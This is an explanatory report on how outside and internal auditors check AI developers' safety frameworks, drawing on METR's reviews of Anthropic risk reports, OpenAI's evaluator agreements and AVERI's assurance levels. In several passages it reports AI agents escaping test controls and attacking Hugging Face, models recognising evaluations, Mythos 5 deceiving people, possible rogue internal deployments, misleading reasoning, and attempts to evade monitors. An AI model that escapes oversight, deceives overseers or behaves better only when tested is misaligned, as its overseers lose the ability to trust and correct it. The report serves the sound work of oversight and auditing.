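This reply does not settle the matter, because OpenAI names the newer document as its official framework under the California law. But the allegation about tiers is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and does not plainly promise to publish them. The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain, since OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of this risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. An auditor with access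 to the internal reports on the three models could find out whether OpenAI never did the assessment or did it but did not publish it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported claims fall under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not breach of a safety framework. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major developer faces.

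The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If a state with subpoena power has this much trouble getting records, a hired reviewer should agree with the company on access before starting work, and say in the report what the company withheld.

### How internal auditors would do this work

Internal auditors could check a release before it happens, while an outside reviewer might see it months later. Jonas Schuett, who also worked on the compliance review proposal, was among the first to argue that AI developers should have an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues summarise the likely difficulties he identified in 2024: audits can slow down releases, auditors need rare technical skills, and it is hard for them to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

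Gomez and colleagues develop the idea into a practical design with three levels of audit, all of which can apply to OpenAI's promise to test models before deployment. At the governance level, auditors would check who approved each release and whether that person had seen the results. At the system level, they could try to send a dummy model through the release process without test records, to see whether anything stops it. At the model level, they would repeat some of the tests and check whether the questions measure the intended danger.

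Governance audits cost the least and disrupt developers the least because auditors rely mainly on documents and interviews, so a company may be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, to show why this is risky. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but investigators found that it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers then used. Auditors who read only the policies could have concluded that the company was managing the risk. To find the problem, they would have had to pick known weaknesses and check whether the affected machines had received the fix.

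The same could happen with a developer's monitoring. In an August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general quoted press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests. These accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, an auditor would not have found the gap by reading a policy that required constant monitoring, but might have found it in system logs.

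Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit function. An in-house team knows the company and keeps sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt the team's impartiality. Auditors who come from the safety team also need a period away from it before they judge controls they designed. An outside firm can start quickly and appears more independent, but the company must share more sensitive information with it. In a shared arrangement, an internal head of audit plans the work and brings in specialists where needed. Gomez and colleagues consider this the best balance, though it takes more coordination. A company can also change its approach. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

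Internal auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance but suggest more frequent checks on models and fast-changing safeguards after an incident or when a model crosses a threshold. Auditors can also do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance and could still take up half the time between two major releases.

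Software can check some controls continuously. To check the promise in the worked example, a program could compare the deployment log with the evaluation log every hour and alert the auditors to any model deployed without finished tests. Someone must also audit the program and check that nobody can deploy a model without creating a log entry.

Gomez and colleagues use the same four kinds of information as Homewood and colleagues, and show how lacking each kind limits what auditors can conclude. Without operational information, auditors can judge only the design of controls. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of daily operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Without technical information, auditors can say very little about the models themselves.

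A company can give auditors partial access. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the written reasoning of two models, for a limited time and at a limited rate, so that Apollo could look for signs of scheming. If a company refuses access that auditors need, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

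### What developers had in place by late 2026

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a review of its compliance with its safety framework, or described an internal audit function that clearly covers catastrophic risks. Some may have done this work privately, since Anthropic and G42 promised outside reviews and Microsoft promised internal audit.

OpenAI says it carries out ongoing legal and compliance reviews to make sure its risk management follows its framework. It also promises to assess the framework at least once a year and, for the EU code, to draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow it. It does not say whether the people who do this work report to the board, as internal auditors would.

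In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its work from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess monitoring and whether models behave as intended, focusing on one very large training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Their findings could help show whether particular controls work, but none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its framework.

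## What did outside reviewers find when they examined a developer's risk assessments?

Outside reviewers have generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low or very low, but have found weaknesses in its evidence and reasoning. Most of the published reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

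### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published regular risk reports since it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It is required to publish a new one every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In each report, Anthropic describes how its models could cause severe harm, what evidence it has, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It also reviews its past decisions. If a model is dangerous, Anthropic is supposed to say so even when competitors' models are just as dangerous and its own adds little to the total risk.

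The new policy gives Anthropic more freedom than the old one, as long as it can make a strong argument for what it does. The quality of that argument therefore matters more, and outsiders have more reason to check it.

Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, may also request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

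### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic tried out the format before its policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the chance that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the report.

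For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic wanted to keep from the public. They accepted the report's conclusion. Unlike readers of the public version, they could also judge whether Anthropic had good reason to remove each passage, and whether any of the removed passages affected a point on which they disagreed.

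In this work, METR checked Anthropic's case about the risk, much as a financial auditor tests how management made an estimate without producing a separate one. METR said that for a full independent assessment it would have built its own case. A reviewer who only checks the developer's case can find faults in it, but may easily overlook a danger that the developer never raised.

METR's next review, published in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had considered eight routes to catastrophe, including a model doing safety research badly on purpose and a model distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic also made four general claims: that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that it had found no sign of such goals in its tests, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests,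 and that the model could hardly carry out an ambitious harmful plan under Anthropic's monitoring.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, each major claim gets three separate ratings:

- Adequacy of information is about whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill.
- Analytical rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence.
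- Agreement is about whether METR believes the claim, on evidence from the report or from anywhere else.

A claim can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Suppose a developer gives its model twenty tests of a dangerous ability, the model fails them all, and the developer publishes every result. The information is sufficient. But if passing the tests required software that the developer forgot to install, the reasoning is weak, because the model would have failed whatever its abilities. A reviewer might still agree that the model lacks the ability if a university had run similar tests properly and the model failed those too.

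METR rated 15 claims about Opus 4.6. It considered the information sufficient for 14 and did not rate the information for the other. It found significant issues with rigour in 8 of the 15. Yet it agreed with 9 claims and mostly agreed with 5 more. It was uncertain only about the claim that Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

One of METR's two major disagreements concerned these tests. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing this possibility in depth, so good behaviour in them was weaker evidence than it seemed. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

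The other disagreement was about what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit. It relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably reveal dangerous new abilities.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

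Some of METR's ratings depended on information that Anthropic gave it privately. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. After receiving this and other information about the scan, METR downgraded its complaint from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had problems with its method and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

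### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published on May 8, 2026, dealt with a different danger. A model that could do research and development without people might speed up work on weapons, or on still more capable AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. Its argument had four steps:

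1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. Progress in automating AI research is an early sign of what models can do in other dangerous fields.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The answer that implied the least risk was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

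METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats that option as a significant problem. All 16 employees would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 0.1% or at 40%, which is far from very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

METR also thought the survey was too small, but called that a minor issue. Under the sampling formula that auditors use for controls, if 16 employees picked at random all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of staff could still disagree. A larger survey would measure staff opinion more accurately, but even if a thousand employees had chosen "below 50%", readers would not know whether they meant 40% or 0.1%.

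Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had clearly been answering a different question and never directly answered the real one. Eleven people had chosen the lowest option at the start and four more did so after the follow-up, for a total of 15. Anthropic had counted the missing sixteenth answer as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue with the information in the report.

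The follow-up could also have biased the result. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but Anthropic had given it only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, Anthropic checked only for misunderstandings that made the model look stronger. It didn't ask the other eleven whether they had misread the question in a way that made the model look weaker.

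The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, though METR considered this a minor issue. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and its opening line described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

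METR was more concerned about whether staff could judge the matter at all. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could say what the model might do with better tools.

METR also found two gaps in the argument that no survey could have filled. One was in the third step, which claimed that the automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation elsewhere. METR thought this was likely, but Anthropic had offered no real argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields.

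The other gap was between the second step and the last, because AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. METR described a case in which models do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide only the overall direction. The faster progress could bring many of the same dangers as full automation, even though Anthropic could still truthfully say its models had not automated research.

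### Why METR still agreed

METR published two versions of the May review. One, which METR recommends that readers use, covers the risk report as METR received it. The other accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The table gives the ratings from this updated version.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
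| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Risk would be as low if all developers had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need fuller risk reports. | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

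Anthropic was expected to make small corrections, explaining the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. These changes were enough to resolve METR's complaint about information. The complaints about rigour remained because describing the same survey more accurately could not fix them.

METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared other evidence, including benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found the shared evidence useful but not sufficient.

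Months of public use are better evidence here than they would be for most claims about catastrophes. Many companies would have liked to replace their researchers with a cheap model, and if Opus 4.6 could have done the job, some would probably have discovered this and said so.

Anthropic could not have used this evidence when it decided to release the model, though, because the public had not yet tried the model. A developer also cannot get such evidence about a model that only its own staff use. In both situations the developer depends on its own assessment, and METR had found Anthropic's inadequate.

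A developer can therefore reach the right conclusion through a weak assessment, and an auditor who checks only the conclusion will miss the weakness. The weakness becomes dangerous when the developer reuses the method. Suppose the true chance that a model could replace a researcher is 1% this year, 10% next year and 40% the year after. Each year, staff who judged it perfectly would choose "below 50%", and the developer would report that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic seems to have seen part of this problem, since it wrote that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

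METR's own scale can also hide a weak assessment. METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to change METR's view of the main conclusion. It called none of the issues in the May review critical, but said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not then supplied enough. Anthropic thus avoided the worst rating partly because of evidence that was not in its report. An auditor who adopts this scale could rate rigour on the developer's own evidence alone, and use outside evidence only to rate agreement.

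### OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss

METR has also reviewed work by OpenAI, but only the methods behind some experiments, not a full risk report. OpenAI ran these experiments on gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2025 METR published its recommendations for the experiments and what OpenAI had done in response.

Anyone can download the gpt-oss models and run them on their own computers. OpenAI cannot withdraw such a model after release or force users to keep a filter on it, so a mistake in assessing it is unusually hard to correct. It therefore makes sense to review the assessment method early, while the developer can still fix a badly worded question or an unrealistic test and collect better evidence. Anthropic's survey was already over in May, so METR could only recommend a better one for next time.

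### Who decides what a review may say

METR began the May review on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small team confidential material about the evidence behind its claims. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and both final versions on April 27.

The whole process took nine weeks. By the time METR published, Anthropic had built a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report's argument nor METR's review covered.

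Sharing a draft lets a developer correct mistakes and supply missing facts, as Anthropic did with the scan of its training tasks. It also lets the developer press for gentler wording. Publishing two versions is a good safeguard against this, because readers can see what the reviewer thought before the developer changed anything. METR listed the differences between the two versions in an appendix.

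Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before METR published it. Anthropic could require cuts, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic required none. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR said it wanted to limit the company's power to redactions in future.

If a developer can veto a review's publication, readers learn less from the favourable reviews that do appear, because the developer may have blocked unfavourable ones. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. People would have noticed if the review had never appeared, though they would not have known what was in it.

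In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, after Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can now require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

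Other reviewers have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest still need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, and experts have questioned how independent such reviewers can be.

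### Reviews of the August 2026 report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which was METR's concern in March. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which an auditor should not count as independent evidence because Claude is the family of models under assessment.

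In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight, because METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review started before the new terms, so Anthropic still had a veto and could redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that appears to refer to this review.

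METR had far more access when it returned to automated research. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

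METR wrote that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. METR estimated in a companion study that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

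Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement. This is close to the possibility METR had said was missing from Anthropic's argument in May. A developer that looked only for full automation would have found none, even while its rate of progress doubled.

Access to unreleased models also changed the figures. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times on the index Anthropic uses, and said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

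METR was as wary of employees' opinions as it had been in May, although this time employees reported far more change than METR had found. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

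Anthropic made no cuts to the May review, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions about acceleration. The public therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too.

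His second reason is credible, since METR also worries about faster progress. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. METR can help because it has seen the redacted text. It had the right to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on that text, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

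## How far can an auditor get without taking the developer's word?

An auditor can now directly test what a model does and how well some controls work, but still has to take the developer's word for much else. For example, an auditor usually cannot confirm how the developer trained a model, or that the developer has no stronger, undisclosed model. Finding out takes deeper access, more time and more money.

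### The AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an auditor relies on direct evidence instead of representations, which are company statements that the auditor has not checked. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of AI developers, published the scale in January 2026. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

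| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When AVERI expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

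AVERI describes the costs as very uncertain, and its last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot carry out a major cyberattack without expert help, and that a safety committee saw the test results before approving the release.

An AAL-1 auditor uses the model through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses, but can also switch off its safety filters and read its written reasoning. The developer provides an organisation chart, a few internal documents and written statements about training. The auditor runs private cyberattack tests, tries to get past the safeguards, and interviews key staff. The auditor can discover an attack ability that standard tests bring out, or a safeguard that plainly fails, but would probably miss an ability that only a skilled tester could draw out, and would not learn that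 the committee approves releases without reading the results. The auditor also largely takes the developer's word about its training and its other models.

At AAL-2, auditors get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the developer used its computing power, and unredacted safety cases. They repeat some of the developer's cyberattack tests and look for signs that the model did badly on purpose. They compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They also read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff from several departments. This could reveal that the developer reported only its most reassuring results, or that the committee met after the launch. The auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret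 training run.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision and has full access to every model. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists, and follows major decisions as staff make them. Software monitors the models for changes, and an important change automatically lowers the company's certification.

The auditor also does compute accounting, tracing how the company used its computing power. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 units of work last year, and the auditor traces 92 units to known models and services. The company could not have used those chips to train a secret model that needed more than 8 units. The auditor would still miss a secret model trained on chips they didn't know about, and could miss tampering with the monitoring software.

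At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. These auditors should detect even fairly small secret training runs, though they could still miss an entirely new method of evasion. AVERI thinks governments may need this level for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

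AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at both levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but are much less likely to catch fraud.

The levels combine the depth, breadth and duration of an audit, which don't always increase together. An auditor might have AAL-3 access to a company's cyberattack tests but only written statements about its board. A single level for the whole company would hide this difference, so giving a level for each subject would be clearer.

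### Have AVERI's dates held?

AVERI's date for AAL-2 was about right for access but too early for a complete audit. METR's eleven-week study of automated research at Anthropic had roughly AAL-2 access, but it covered only that subject. As of December, no published audit seems to include everything in the AAL-2 description.

AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. The closest arrangement is also at Anthropic, where six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. An AAL-3 auditor would have full access to the models and would need years of monitoring to reach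 the level of confidence AAL-3 requires.

An auditor may want to test a model without revealing the questions, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using a technique that allowed both and could help with AAL-3 and AAL-4. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties first approved the code, and the encrypted questions and weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

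Google DeepMind (2026) described this as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of "frontier class". Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, so "frontier class" is a generous description. But testing a commercial model is a step forward, because in January AVERI knew of such tests only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method needs to become much more efficient before auditors can use it on the largest models. It also can't show whether the company has other models it did not submit.

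### How METR produced its own assessment

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with Anthropic's arguments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR set the question and built its own argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.
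2. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence to judge whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm from inside the companies.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report on the four companies together. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the report.

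METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The assessment covered every model each company was running internally over one month, including any it didn't plan to release. METR hopes to repeat the process in late 2026. For misalignment, periodic assessments make more sense than a review at each release, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before customers use it.

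METR chose the question and wrote the report independently, but some of its evidence was not independent. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes where the evidence came from.

| Question | What the companies told METR | What METR tested or found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | How staff use agents in their own work | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and public information |
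| Would they attempt harm? | Incidents reported privately, and how the companies train their models | Cheating in METR's own tests, and incidents in public documents |
| Would safeguards stop them? | How monitoring works, and whether the companies had trained models to make their reasoning look legible | Experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, and an attempt by a METR researcher to get past Anthropic's monitors |

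One especially important statement from the companies was that they had not intentionally rewarded their models for reasoning that looked clear. A developer can watch for trouble by having software read a model's written reasoning, but a model rewarded in this way might learn to write clear, harmless explanations that don't match what it is doing. METR could examine how misleading the reasoning was in its experiments, but it relied on the companies' statements about what they had meant to do in training. An AAL-2 auditor could check part of this in the training logs.

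METR also disclosed the pilot's other weaknesses. A company could leave without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR noted this in the text only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

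METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, which may have encouraged them to share more. But a customer or regulator cannot tell from the public report which company had the weakest monitoring.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for turning private evidence into a public conclusion without disclosing the evidence, though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. If an auditor writes that a monitor caught 19 of 20 planted attacks, readers have to trust the auditor about that fact, but they can judge its importance for themselves. Readers who are told only that private evidence about the monitor was reassuring have to trust the auditor's judgement as well.

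### When staff tell the auditor something

Apollo Research is one of four outside groups that OpenAI took on in November 2026, and six of its people will spend four months inside the company. Under the terms of the agreement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

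This rule is useful because an engineer may misremember something or know only part of it, and a formal attestation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But the rule also gives the company some control over unwelcome evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in June. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find the logs, readers may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

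In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi was pleased with the four groups OpenAI chose but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

### The case for starting from the developer's assessment

An auditor who starts from the developer's own risk assessment can concentrate on finding what is wrong with it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, sorts the work of outside assessors by its purpose:

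- In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's work. They may repeat its tests, review its methods, or follow its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.
- In a robustness assessment, outsiders use methods of their own, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.
- In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment.

Only the first two are checks on the developer's work. An outside laboratory that helps design a developer's biology test is adding to that work, so it should not later confirm that the test was sound.

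For example, a developer might set its limit at 20 successes on 100 hacking tasks and find that its model succeeds at 12. An assessor who repeats the test gets 13, which confirms the result. Another assessor gives the model better software and more time, and it succeeds at 27. The developer reported its result honestly but had not found out what a determined attacker could get from the model. A careful reviewer of the method might have caught this without running the test, by asking why the developer ended each attempt after ten minutes.

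Developers' best argument for confirmatory work is that they know their systems better than anyone else. Their staff know which tests broke, which version had a fault, and what changed late in training, all of which an outsider might need weeks to learn. The Forum also stresses that outside assessments complement rather than replace a developer's internal safety processes and governance. If an auditor wrote the risk assessment, executives could blame the auditor when it proved wrong, and the auditor would have a stake in defending it.

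Repeating everything also takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum says assessors more often repeat only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Each person who sees how a safeguard works could also leak the details, so the Forum wants assessors to have only the information they need.

People who want auditors to assess the risks from scratch can accept that developers know more. The auditors would interview the developer's staff and read their records, but wouldn't start from the staff's conclusions. A financial auditor who makes a separate estimate of a bank's bad loans does not become responsible for the bank's accounts. The costs are also modest by industry standards. On AVERI's estimate, AAL-2 audits of all twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues graded would cost at least $12 million. To limit leaks, auditors can work on monitored company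 computers or use secure enclaves.

### The case for starting afresh

The developer decides which dangers to assess, which results to count as evidence and how much risk is acceptable. It also profits if the assessment is favourable. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that the most capable systems need guardrails, and that "it isn't just the companies" who should certify them. AVERI wants auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to change the audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

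Desai warns that a developer can agree to a narrow scope and get a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. The same can happen with reports from firms like hers, which sell such assessments.

The Forum's advice on choosing an assessment has a related problem, because it depends on how far a model is from a dangerous threshold, and the developer usually judges that. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near one might also benefit from robustness testing. In the hacking example, 12 successes looks comfortably below 20, so the developer might order only a confirmatory review, and the independent test that would have produced 27 would never be run. An auditor could avoid this by running a short test of their own on every major model before choosing how much to rely on the developer.

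Defenders of the developer's assessment can point out that an auditor who starts afresh still needs facts from the developer. METR wrote its own assessment and still needed the companies to describe their monitoring and training. Shlegeris separates fact generation, such as running a test or trying to break into a system, from evidence analysis, which is working out what the facts imply together. He suspects that in the most dangerous period, outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts, and companies should report the rest. He also thinks the two jobs require different skills and that one organisation need not do both.

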